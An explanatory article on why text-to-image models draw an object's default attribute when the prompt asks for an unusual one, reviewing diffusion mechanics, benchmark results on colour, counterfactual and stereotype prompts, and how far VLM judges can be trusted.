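# Why text-to-image models ignore unusual attributes, and how well the remedies work

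## What goes wrong when a prompt asks for an unusual attribute?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When asked for "a blue tomato", it may draw a red one. *Inpaint Biases* (2024) gives the example of a blue banana that comes out yellow. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found that FLUX.1, an openly released image model, often makes the object red when the prompt asks for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate.

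Red is the tomato's default attribute, meaning the one a model gives it when the prompt names none. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call such defaults implicit assumptions, and their standard example is that a prompt for roses produces red ones. Defaults go well beyond colour. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, give the example of wedding cakes, which models always draw as tall, tiered and white. They call an unrequested detail like this an "attribute hallucination" and distinguish it from a requested detail that the model renders wrongly.

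That separation matters because a model with a strong default can often still draw something else when asked. *DIMCIM* (2025) measures the two separately, with one metric for what a model draws by default and another for what it can draw on request. Orgad and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a publicly available model, using a classifier to decide whether each image looked more like the plain prompt ("a pack of roses") or the specific one ("a pack of blue roses"). With the plain prompt, 10.5% of images looked more like the specific version, compared with 98% with the specific prompt. However, they had already excluded the prompts that the model rendered poorly, keeping 104 of 147, so the 98% shows only that the model can depart from its default, not how often unusual requests succeed.

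In an override, the default attribute appears although the prompt asks for another. Mazur and colleagues generated 30 images for each of eight prompts that asked for a usually red object in another colour. The requested colour appeared in 36.2% of the images, and the object was still red in 62.9%. The object itself was almost always intact. They picked these prompts to expose the problem, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common overrides are in everyday use.

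A rare pair is an object and an attribute that are each common in the training data but seldom occur together. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a thorny dolphin". The training data may contain plenty of dolphins and plenty of thorns, while the probability of the combination is close to zero. A blue tomato is also a rare pair, but there the tomato's usual color, red, competes with blue, whereas a zebra-striped rock has little such competition because rocks have no single usual pattern.

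### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most research on this failure concerns diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. The prompt first passes through a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. A word's embedding can carry information from other words in the prompt. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the embedding of "cat" already carries some information from "blue", as Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues point out in *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). Stable Diffusion also pads every prompt to 77 tokens. The embeddings of the filler tokens, called padding embeddings, also reach the image generator, and Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) found in *Magnet* that they affect which attributes appear.

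The generator does not work on pixels. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion the latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, with four numbers at each position, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Training takes the latent of a real image, $z_0$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula:

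$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls as the step $t$ rises, so a small $t$ leaves the image nearly clean and a large $t$ leaves almost nothing but noise. The network receives $z_t$, the step and the prompt's embeddings, and learns to predict the noise.

To generate a new image, the model runs the process backwards, starting from pure random noise fixed by a number called the seed. The network predicts the noise in the latent and the program removes some of it. These two steps repeat, typically 50 times in Stable Diffusion and as few as four in the fast version of FLUX.1. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. The same prompt gives a different image with a different seed, so a single image is weak evidence of what a model can or cannot produce.

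The words enter at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each position in the latent supplies a vector called a query, collected in a matrix $Q$. Each token supplies a key and a value, collected in $K$ and $V$. In the notation of Orgad and colleagues,

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. For each position in the image, $M$ holds a set of weights over the tokens that add up to one, and the output $O$ is the average of the tokens' values under those weights. Take the weights for a single token and lay them out over the image, and the result is a cross-attention map: a grid showing how strongly each region draws on that word. For the tomato to come out blue, the region that becomes the tomato has to take in "blue" from somewhere, either from the token itself or from the trace of it in the other embeddings.

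Most diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's effect. The model predicts the noise without the text, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and with the text, $\epsilon_c$. Guidance then extrapolates from the first prediction past the second, giving $\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$, where the guidance scale $\omega$ is above one.

Newer diffusion models still denoise a latent repeatedly, but they combine text and image differently. Mazur and colleagues describe FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as using a transformer that processes text tokens and image tokens in parallel streams, with joint attention letting each stream use information from the other. The text vectors therefore change during generation too.

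Other image models are autoregressive, meaning they represent a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Unified models, which both interpret and generate images, vary in design. According to *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), Chameleon, Emu3 and Janus are autoregressive throughout, Transfusion and BAGEL run text and image diffusion through one transformer, and OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image pass the internal states of a vision-language model (a network that takes in both pictures and text) to a separate diffusion transformer. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes another group, which starts from masked image tokens and fills them in.

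All of these designs have trouble with rare pairs of concepts. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 113 pairs of concepts that seldom occur together and on matched common pairs. A vision-language model (VLM) judge scored whether each image matched its prompt, and all ten models scored lower on the rare pairs. The diffusion models fell from 0.94–0.99 on common pairs to 0.83–0.90 on rare ones, and the unified models fell from 0.92–0.98 to 0.80–0.90.

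### Four ways to get the attribute wrong

An override is easy to confuse with other errors that leave an object the wrong colour. *TIAM* (Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three of these errors with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares them with an override from Mazur and colleagues.

| Failure | Prompt | What appears | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | a blue pomegranate | a red pomegranate | the object's own default |
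| Swap | a blue cat and a yellow car | a yellow cat and a blue car | the words describing the other object |
| Leakage | a red bus driving down the street | a red bus, with red on the wall too | a word that spreads past its object |
| Missing object | a lion and a bear | a lion but no bear | one object never forms |

Swap and leakage are failures of attribute binding, which means giving each attribute in the prompt to the object it grammatically describes. Both produce a wrong colour that appears elsewhere in the prompt. If a model overrides a request for a blue pomegranate and draws a red one, the prompt never mentioned red, so a binding error can't explain the colour and a remedy for binding may not help.

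Researchers do not always draw the line there. Chefer and colleagues call a missing object "catastrophic neglect", and they use incorrect binding to cover both an attribute that appears on the wrong object and one that appears on no object. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a correction method called SynGen, distinguishes between a leak onto another object in the prompt, a leak onto something not in the prompt, and "attribute neglect", where the attribute is absent. An override is a case of attribute neglect in which the model draws the default attribute instead.

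Ni and colleagues show an example in which the prompt "a butterfly shaped bowl" produced an ordinary bowl and a separate butterfly. A checker that looks only for a bowl and a butterfly would pass this image, even though the bowl has the wrong shape.

Scores for binding can hide overrides in a similar way. In a study by Rassin and colleagues, human raters judged images generated from prompts with uncommon modifiers, such as "a pink spotted panda". With unmodified Stable Diffusion, 47.8% of attributes appeared on the right object and 30.4% appeared on something they did not describe, so at least 21.8% appeared on nothing. Some of those must have been missing because the model left out their objects, since it omitted 26.2% of the things named in the prompts. Others may have been overrides, but the three scores don't measure how many.

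### The sunflower and the flamingo

Rassin and colleagues open with a clear example of the problem, the prompt "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo". A model may respond with a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. They present this as a binding error, and it looks like one, since the two colours are swapped.

But sunflowers are usually yellow and flamingos are usually pink, so a model that ignored both colour words and drew each object in its default colour would produce the same picture. The image could therefore result from one swap or two overrides, and there is no way to tell which from the image alone. The causes could also work together, if the model links colours to objects only weakly and so favours the more familiar arrangement.

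Different colours would help distinguish a swap from two overrides. With the prompt "a blue sunflower and a green flamingo", a swap would give a green sunflower and a blue flamingo, while two overrides would again give a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. Different objects can also help. The yellow cat and blue car from Grimal and colleagues are much better evidence of a swap than the sunflower is, because neither colour is the obvious default for its object.

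An even simpler test is to drop one of the objects. "A pink sunflower" has no second object to swap colors with, so yellow petals are an override. Pink may also leak into the background, but the leak does not explain the yellow. If the sunflower is pink on its own but yellow beside the flamingo, the result is less conclusive. The second object clearly matters, but the default may still have influenced the direction of the error.

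Even single-object prompts, which are considered easy, can fail when the object has a strong default colour. Grimal and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could colour one object correctly but did worse with more objects. However, their test used everyday categories such as cars and trucks, which come in many colours. In the experiment by Mazur and colleagues, the white stop sign, black ladybug and blue pomegranate showed the requested colour in only 16.7% of their images combined. Two other prompts, for objects less strongly associated with red, reached 66.7% and 83.3%. The same model produced all of these images, so a general inability to apply colour words is unlikely to explain the difference.

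### Entangled prompts and their other names

An entangled prompt requests an unusual attribute for an object whose usual attribute is so tied to it in training that the requested one is hard to obtain. The phrase has no settled definition, and researchers have used "entanglement" for several other problems. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature entanglement" for nouns of similar kinds that spoil each other's images and for adjectives that affect too much of the image. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) uses "entanglement" for two nouns that fuse into one object. For example, "a silver salmon and a feather" yields a feather with the outline of a salmon. Zhuang and colleagues apply the term to concepts that mix in the padding embeddings. The closest match to the meaning used here is the "object–attribute entanglement" of Lei and colleagues.

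Papers that study the override usually name it after the part of the process they examine. Zhuang and colleagues use "attribute bias" to mean that an object is more strongly associated with some attributes than others, as a banana is with yellow rather than blue. They measure it in the text encoder's vectors, before any image exists. Ni and colleagues use "prior dominance" to describe how the familiar version of the object suppresses the rare attribute during denoising. Jiang and colleagues use "common knowledge bias" for the learned association behind both.

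Two other terms describe the prompt. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) say a "contextual contradiction" arises when training entangles concept A with concept C, and the prompt pairs A with a concept B that conflicts with C. A blue tomato fits this definition, because tomatoes are associated with red. So does a butterfly in a bee's hive, because butterflies usually sit on flowers. Jiang and colleagues call any object with an unusual attribute a "rare concept", and their examples include a hairy octopus and a cheerleading toad.

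Making an octopus hairy mostly means adding something. An override, such as making a tomato blue, also means removing the usual red, which is harder if the model defaults to red. Tests built on rare concepts mix the two kinds of request, so a method can raise its overall score on them without fixing a single override.

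## How often do current models ignore an unusual attribute?

Benchmarks rarely count overrides directly. A direct count needs prompts that contradict a known default and a record of whether the default appeared in the failed images. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests social stereotypes instead of colours. In the scenes where the open model Qwen-Image had its strongest defaults, it drew the stereotype in 31% of the images when the prompt asked for the opposite. The evidence for colours is less direct. Nine open models matched the requested colour about 20 percentage points less often on fruit and vegetables than on clothes, and overrides probably explain part of that difference.

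### What the older benchmarks miss

T2I-CompBench and GenEval, two widely used benchmarks from 2023, have no separate score for attributes that contradict an object's usual appearance. Both test composition, meaning whether a model can put several described things into one picture. GenEval's 553 prompts include both single colours and combinations of colours.

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an enlarged version of T2I-CompBench, contains 1,000 prompts each for colour, shape and texture. Each prompt names at least two objects with an attribute each, such as "a green bench and a red car". A question-answering model called BLIP is shown the image and asked "a green bench?" and "a red car?" separately, and the image's score is the product of the probabilities BLIP gives to "yes". On colour, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.38, its larger successor Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL)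 0.59, FLUX.1 0.74, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 0.78 and Stable Diffusion 3 0.81. A swap and an override lower the score in the same way, so these figures don't show how often each occurs.

Each category in the benchmark has 300 test prompts. In 200 of them ("seen"), the adjective–noun pairs also occur in the benchmark's 700 training prompts, and in the other 100 ("unseen") they do not. This split is only a rough guide to which pairs are rare, because it is based on those training prompts and not on the billions of captions that an image model learned from. An unseen pair could therefore be ordinary, though Huang and colleagues note that the unseen prompts tend to contain more uncommon combinations.

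The paper reports results by split for only one model, a version of Stable Diffusion 2 fine-tuned for the study on its own best images for the training prompts. Its score fell from 0.72 on seen pairs to 0.54 on unseen ones for colour, from 0.55 to 0.34 for shape, and from 0.76 to 0.36 for texture. The paper calls the unseen results "slightly lower", which understates the fall in the texture score of more than half. Because this model had been trained on the seen pairs, the fall could come from that training, the rarity of the unseen pairs, or both. Results by split for a model without that training would have been much more informative.

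Human graders reached different results in *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), which tested five open models on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure. The graders marked each image right or wrong. On colour binding, Flux and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, while SDXL succeeded 40% of the time. One colour prompt was "a miniature red sheep driving a white car". This is a hard case because a model could make the sheep white either by override, since sheep are usually white, or by swapping the sheep's colour with the car's. If many of the other colour prompts were like this one, recent models would seem to handle unusual colours well, at least when the grader accepts any shade of red.

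The same models did much worse on other unusual requests than on colour. The four newer models succeeded 37% to 63% of the time on prompts for unusual textures, such as a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper, and 18% to 46% of the time on prompts that rule out something expected, such as a city park with no trees or grass. No model succeeded more than 7% of the time on prompts for the opposite of a normal relation between things. Each figure rests on about 30 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 93% and 7% is far too large to be noise. A good colour score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle other kinds of unusual request.

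### Fruit, vegetables and animals

*GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed data on colour. The benchmark has 44,464 prompts covering 108 objects and more than 400 colours. About 18,000 of them name one object and one colour, such as "a red apple". The others put the object in a scene, add more coloured objects, give the colour as a numerical code, or ask for a second object to match the colour of the first. Nine models each generated four images per prompt.

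Scoring starts with a small VLM, which confirms that the object is in the picture. A segmentation model then outlines the object, and the program removes parts that should not count, such as a car's windows and tyres. It converts the remaining pixels to CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness ($L^*$) and two for colour ($a^*$ and $b^*$), in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Real objects have highlights and shadows, so the program finds the direction in the $a^*b^*$ plane along which the pixels vary most, projects the pixels onto it and takes the average as the object's dominant colour.

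The program then compares this colour with the target and with the target's nearest neighbours in the same list of colour names. It measures the distance in the $a^*b^*$ plane, the overall perceptual difference and the difference in hue. An image passes only if all three are below a threshold, typically 5, which represents a just noticeable difference.

Under these rules, accuracy on colour names ranged from 30% for Janus-Pro to 50% for Sana and Stable Diffusion 3.5. A model can fail without ignoring the colour word, because the averages include hundreds of fine shades, such as "moderate purplish pink" and "light bluish green". If a prompt asks for a moderate purplish pink banana and the model draws a plain pink one, the image fails even though the model did not default to yellow.

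The coarsest list, with 29 colours, reduces this problem. The table gives the percentage of images that passed with that list for all seven object categories except tools and sports goods.

| Model | Clothes | Furniture and household | Vehicles | Animals | Fruit and vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 60 | 51 | 57 | 42 | 37 |
| PixArt-alpha | 62 | 64 | 56 | 56 | 39 |
| PixArt-sigma | 59 | 63 | 52 | 48 | 47 |
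| Sana | 62 | 58 | 51 | 58 | 40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 64 | 62 | 59 | 52 | 39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 55 | 57 | 49 | 50 | 37 |
| Janus-Pro | 46 | 42 | 36 | 26 | 19 |
| OmniGen2 | 61 | 61 | 46 | 41 | 38 |
| BLIP3-o | 48 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 42 |

Every model scored lower on fruit and vegetables than on clothes, by an average of 20 points. Fruit and vegetables were the worst of the seven categories for eight of the nine models, all except BLIP3-o. Butt and colleagues attribute this to default colours, since a shirt can be any colour but a banana is nearly always yellow in the training data.

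They say the same of animals, but the pattern is much weaker there. Models scored only about five points lower on animals than on vehicles on average, and Sana and Stable Diffusion 3 scored slightly higher on animals. One possible reason is that the category includes cats, dogs and horses, which come in several colours, as well as zebras and goldfish, which mostly don't.

The 20-point difference is better evidence of a default effect than the raw scores. Even the coarse list contains colours like "yellowish pink" and "olive brown", which a model can get wrong for reasons unrelated to an object's default colour. But that difficulty should affect shirts about as much as bananas, so it mostly cancels out in the comparison. The difference probably understates the effect, because the colour lists are the same for every object. The fruit prompts therefore include yellow bananas as well as blue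 ones, and the easy cases raise the average.

The outlines are a more awkward problem. Butt and colleagues had GPT-4o list the parts to exclude for each object, and it listed "peel" for bananas and oranges and "fur" for cats and dogs. A program that followed these lists would discard the surface it was supposed to measure. The lists also exclude a couch's upholstery and a book's cover, so the error doesn't obviously count against fruit and animals in particular, but it does make small differences between categories hard to trust.

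The benchmark also does not report which colour appeared when the requested one did not. If the prompt asks for a blue banana, a green banana and a yellow one both count as misses, so the override rate could be anything up to the miss rate.

Other objects in the scene lowered the scores even more than a strong default did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 50% on single objects, 21% when the prompt placed the object in a scene, and 11% when several objects had their own colours. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, human graders gave the same model 97% for colour binding. The prompts differ, but most of the difference in scores probably comes from how strictly the colours were graded, since a person checking for a red sheep does not measure whether its colour is within a just noticeable difference of the target.

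### Can a vision-language model judge the result?

Most benchmarks rely on a VLM judge because human grading is slow and expensive. If the judge has learned that tomatoes are red, it might overlook an unusual color, just as the image model does.

Butt and colleagues tested seven VLMs on 2,464 computer-rendered images of 14 objects whose exact colours were known. The best VLM got 27% right when it had to name a colour from a list of 29 without multiple-choice options, and the best score with options was 46%. On yes/no questions about whether an object had a given colour, the best VLM scored 49% in the main results but 64% in a fuller appendix table. The appendix also shows that the best VLMs reached 73% on the yes/no questions that used a colour name instead of a numerical code. The team's own pixel method scored 96% on the same images.

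These figures show that VLMs are poor at telling similar shades apart. This matters less for overrides, where the judge usually only has to tell blue from red. The pixel method was tested on easy pictures, each with one clean object, so its 96% may not hold for generated images with clutter and odd lighting.

The wording of the question matters too. Hayes and colleagues found that for some kinds of failure, a VLM that had seen the original prompt was more likely to confirm that the image matched it. They tested VQAScore, a common measure in which a VLM estimates how likely an image is to show what the prompt describes. On prompts where at least one model had succeeded and at least one had failed, VQAScore agreed with human graders 58% of the time overall and 84% of the time on colour binding. Their own method asks the VLM a specific question, such as how many dogs are in the picture, and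 has a language model compare the answer with the prompt. It agreed with human graders 67% of the time.

This suggests that a test of overrides should ask the judge what colour the tomato is without revealing that the prompt said blue. In a similar test by Dai and colleagues, the judge never sees the image prompt and has to choose between two attributes, listed in random order, or "neither". Two judges, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, gave the same label to 77% of images and opposite attributes to only 0.8%. Nearly all their disagreements were about whether the image showed either attribute clearly enough to count.

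### Scenes that break the rules of the real world

A counterfactual prompt asks for something contrary to how the world usually looks. Some change a law of nature or society rather than just a colour. Lei and colleagues built a benchmark of these, Counterfactual-World (CF-World). They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate candidate scenarios from school textbook principles in physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Five of the co-authors reviewed 3,000 of them and kept 1,092.

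Each scenario has three prompts. In one example, the factual prompt asks for a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit counterfactual prompt states that the water's surface tension is infinitely strong and that the person walks on top of the water. The implicit prompt changes the surface tension but leaves the model to work out the result. The explicit prompts are the most relevant to overrides because they state what the picture should show, so a model can fail only by not drawing it. Failures on the implicit prompts may be failures of reasoning instead.

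Two VLM judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored every image from 0 to 1. The score depended mostly on whether the image showed the scenario's key feature, less on the consistency of the rest of the scene, and very little on image quality. The table shows the range of average scores for ten open models and four closed ones: Google's Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0.

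| Models | Judge | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open | Qwen3-VL | 0.74–0.88 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.16–0.30 |
| Ten open | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66–0.83 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Four closed | Qwen3-VL | 0.91–0.95 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Four closed | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.52–0.67 |

The closed models did better than the open ones. All of them scored at least 0.63 on explicit counterfactual prompts, while no open model scored above 0.48. Their scores also fell less from factual to counterfactual scenes, so better drawing in general does not fully explain their lead.

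The size of the fall is less certain, because the scoring changed between levels. Lei and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to be "objective and balanced" on factual images but "strict, adversarial" on counterfactual ones, after it gave high scores to quite ordinary-looking pictures in early trials. They also set a scenario's counterfactual scores to zero whenever the model scored below 0.5 on the factual version, which lowers weaker models' scores most. It is safer to compare models at the same level than to compare scores between levels.

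Two people scored 1,000 of the images to check the judges. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.85 with each other. On explicit counterfactual images, their average score had a kappa of 0.70 with Qwen3-VL and 0.58 with Gemini 3 Pro. The judges were therefore useful but noticeably worse than a second person, and Gemini was weakest on the prompts that matter most here. Gemini also agreed with people better on images from Nano Banana Pro, a model from its own family (0.84), than on images from the open model FLUX.2-dev (0.58). Qwen3-VL showed no such difference.

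Lei and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of the real world can make a model worse at counterfactual prompts, an effect they call "prior lock-in". Their main example is Qwen-Image, which beat FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.84 against 0.82 over five seeds) but lost to it on explicit counterfactual ones (0.34 against 0.43). The difference between these two models is real, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. In the full table, the closed models are best at both kinds of prompt. Among the open models, BAGEL-CoT has the highest score on both when Qwen3-VL is the judge.

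BAGEL-CoT is the version of the model BAGEL that reasons in text before it draws. Over five seeds, reasoning raised BAGEL's explicit counterfactual score from 0.30 to 0.44 and its implicit score from 0.17 to 0.29. The explicit score rose even though explicit prompts already describe the result and leave little to work out. Perhaps writing out the scene in its own words gives the model a clearer description to draw from.

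A simpler test by Lei and colleagues suggests that a good part of the trouble with CF-World is not due to defaults. They wrote 198 prompts that apply 33 rules to plain symbolic elements, in a normal and an altered form, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Without realistic scenery, the test should mainly measure the ability to follow the rule. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on the normal rules and 0.52 on the altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. These models were bad at following both kinds of rule, but the normal ones should have been easy if defaults were the main obstacle. Janus-Pro's score did drop sharply, from 0.19 to 0.07, but it was very low to begin with.

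CF-World is a poor estimate of how often a model would fail to draw a blue tomato when asked. A low score can mean that the model defaulted to the usual attribute, failed to apply the rule or had trouble composing a complicated scene, and the benchmark doesn't separate these failures.

### Rare pairs and reworded prompts

The same study's rare-pair test removes the rules and keeps only the unusual combination. All ten open models scored lower on rare pairs than on common ones, with drops ranging from 0.07 for BAGEL-CoT to 0.15 for three other unified models.

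Lei and colleagues call this test "attribute decoupling", but it may contain few attributes. The 113 rare pairs come from LC-Mis, a 2024 dataset of concept pairs that image models tend to get wrong. Lei and colleagues do not count how many of the 113 involve an attribute such as a colour, and they describe benchmarks of this type as combining unrelated objects. The judge's instructions require "Entity A" and "Entity B" to be visible and the relationship between them to match the prompt. An image scores zero if either entity is missing or the two have blended together. These criteria suit a picture of two objects, but they do not fit a blue tomato, because blue is not a separate entity.

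The result is still useful because it measures the effect of rarity alone, when no strong default conflicts with the request. Rarity lowers the score modestly, by about a tenth. The drop from clothes to fruit in the colour benchmark was larger, though the two scales are too different for a strict comparison.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether names trigger the defaults. In the explicit counterfactual prompts, they replaced the name of the key object or attribute with a description and kept the altered law unchanged. If the word "tomato" makes models default to red, describing a round, juicy fruit without naming it might weaken that default. The table lists the gains and, as a rough guide to the noise, the standard deviation of each model's score on the original prompts across five seeds.

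| Model | Label in the study | Gain from rewording | Variation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | diffusion | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Show-o2 | unified | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| Z-image | diffusion | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | unified | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| OmniGen2 | unified | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| SANA 1.5 | diffusion | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| BAGEL | unified | 0.02 | 0.012 |
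| BAGEL-CoT | unified | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| Janus-Pro | unified | 0.01 | 0.011 |

Any one of the five smallest gains could easily be noise, but all ten gains are positive, which would be unlikely if rewording did nothing. Names probably have some effect, but it is small compared with the gap between the factual and counterfactual scores.

The study draws a much bolder conclusion, that there are "two regimes" of entanglement. On this account, diffusion models tie the default attribute to the particular wording, so rewording the prompt can avoid it, while unified models tie it to their representation of the concept itself, so rewording barely helps. If so, changing the prompt or text encoder might be enough for diffusion models but not for unified ones.

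The table does not support this. Show-o2, a unified model, gained more than three of the four diffusion models did. The average gain was 0.045 for diffusion models and 0.032 for unified ones, and without FLUX.2-dev the diffusion average drops to 0.03. The labels are also unreliable. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 share a basic design in which a vision-language model feeds a diffusion transformer, yet Qwen-Image is labeled diffusion here and OmniGen2 unified. With ten models and one clear outlier, there is no good reason to believe in two regimes.

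Replacing the name with a description may also tell the model more about what to draw, which could help whether or not the name carries a default. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. When they had GPT-4 expand their colour prompts from about 8 words to 24, SDXL's colour score barely changed, going from 0.59 to 0.58. However, those prompts described two objects, and SDXL is an older model.

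### Strong defaults and good prompt-following in the same model

A model with a strong default may still follow a request to depart from it. Dai and colleagues used the same scene to measure both how strong the default is and how well the model follows the request, because measuring them on different prompts can't show whether the default gets in the way.

Their benchmark has 1,831 sets of three prompts, based on stereotypes that people wrote for two earlier tests of language models. The neutral prompt leaves the attribute open, as in "a mover helping with relocation". The stereotype prompt specifies a man and the anti-stereotype prompt specifies a woman, with everything else unchanged. Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral prompt. When the prompt asked for a woman, it still drew a man in every image the team sampled.

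Across the whole benchmark, with Qwen3-VL as the judge, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of neutral images and its opposite in 5%. It followed 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests for the opposite. Dai and colleagues then used the three neutral images in each set to sort the sets by how strong the default was.

When none of Qwen-Image's three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype and requests for its opposite each succeeded about 38% of the time. When all three showed it, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. Qwen-Image can therefore follow requests that go against its strongest defaults, but it still fails on nearly half of them.

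Requests for the opposite of the stereotype succeeded more often in scenes with a strong default than in scenes with none. Many sets without a default probably involve attributes that are hard to show in any picture, which makes requests for both the stereotype and its opposite fail, so the difference doesn't show that a default helps. For nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, the model rarely got both requests right with the same seed, and the judge usually answered "neither" for neutral images.

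The effect of the default is clearer in how the requests failed. Without a default, only 2.8% of the images for opposite requests showed the stereotype, and most failures showed neither attribute. With the strongest default, 31% showed the stereotype and about 15% showed neither, so two-thirds of the failures were overrides. The colour benchmarks don't break failures down this way.

The pattern reappeared with GPT-5.4 as the judge and with three new seeds. It was even stronger on Stable Diffusion 3, which had played no part in choosing the prompts. In the scenes with that model's strongest defaults, requests for the stereotype succeeded 59 percentage points more often than requests for the opposite, and 48% of the images for opposite requests showed the stereotype.

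These percentages apply to prompts chosen to reveal a default. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 candidates and kept those where Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, so the rates for ordinary prompts should be lower. Social attributes also differ from colours. A model has probably seen some photographs of women who work as movers, but it may have seen almost no blue tomatoes. However, a colour is much easier to draw and recognise than many of the traits in this benchmark. The 31% is good evidence that a strong default can override an explicit request, but it isn't an estimate of how often models ignore unusual colours.

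The team also tried to weaken the defaults on neutral prompts, either by rewriting the prompt or by shifting its embeddings away from the stereotype. The best versions raised a combined score for lower bias and a faithful scene by 9.5 points out of 100 when the method was given the stereotype in advance, but by only 2.9 points when it had to look the stereotype up. The team did not test whether weakening the default makes prompts that ask for the opposite of the stereotype succeed more often.

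Newer closed models have similarly strong defaults. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotypical the neutral images were, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image. GPT Image 2 drew the scene in the prompt in 99.6% of the images it returned, and Nano Banana 2 did so in 98.2%. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession.

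However, Dai and colleagues gave these two models only the neutral prompts, which they could satisfy without departing from their defaults. Closed models scored high in CF-World, so they would probably follow more of the contrary requests than Qwen-Image does. It is still unknown how many of their remaining failures would be overrides.

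## Why does a common pairing in the training data become a default?

Rarity can't be the whole explanation for overrides, although it is the usual one. Ni and colleagues, for example, use it to explain why a model leaves the thorns off a thorny dolphin. But a text-to-image model learns which images go with which captions, and a caption's rarity does not change what its images look like. If only one caption in a billion read "a blue tomato", and its image always showed one, a perfect model given that prompt would draw a blue tomato every time.

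The model learns $p(\text{image} \mid \text{caption})$ rather than $p(\text{image})$. Blue tomatoes are rare among all images, but that doesn't affect what the images captioned "a blue tomato" show. Real models can get close to learning this conditional distribution when the labels are clean. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) trained a diffusion model on coloured handwritten digits, with some pairs of digit and colour more common than others, and the model drew the requested pair 99.98% of the time.

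An override must therefore have another cause. The model might miss part of the prompt's meaning, or its training data might contain captions that don't match their images or too few examples to learn from. Rarity makes each of these problems worse.

### When a model misses the grammar

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 captions in the training data contain both "blue" and "tomato". Of these, 950 describe red tomatoes on a blue plate and 50 describe blue tomatoes.

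A model that follows the grammar can tell the two kinds of caption apart. All 50 captions that describe a blue tomato come with a picture of one, so the model learns to draw blue tomatoes on request. A model that registers the words but not their grammar has no way to separate the 50 from the 950. It learns that when "blue" and "tomato" appear together, the tomato is blue 5% of the time:

$$P(\text{blue tomato} \mid \text{“blue”, “tomato”}) = \frac{50}{50 + 950} = 0.05$$

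For this model, the figure depends heavily on how rare blue tomatoes are in the data. With 950 of them instead of 50, it would rise to 50%. For the model that follows the grammar, it would be 100% in both cases.

A model could also fall between these extremes. If it used the grammar for 80% of its images and only the words for the rest, it would draw a blue tomato 81% of the time, and nearly all of its failures would show red tomatoes.

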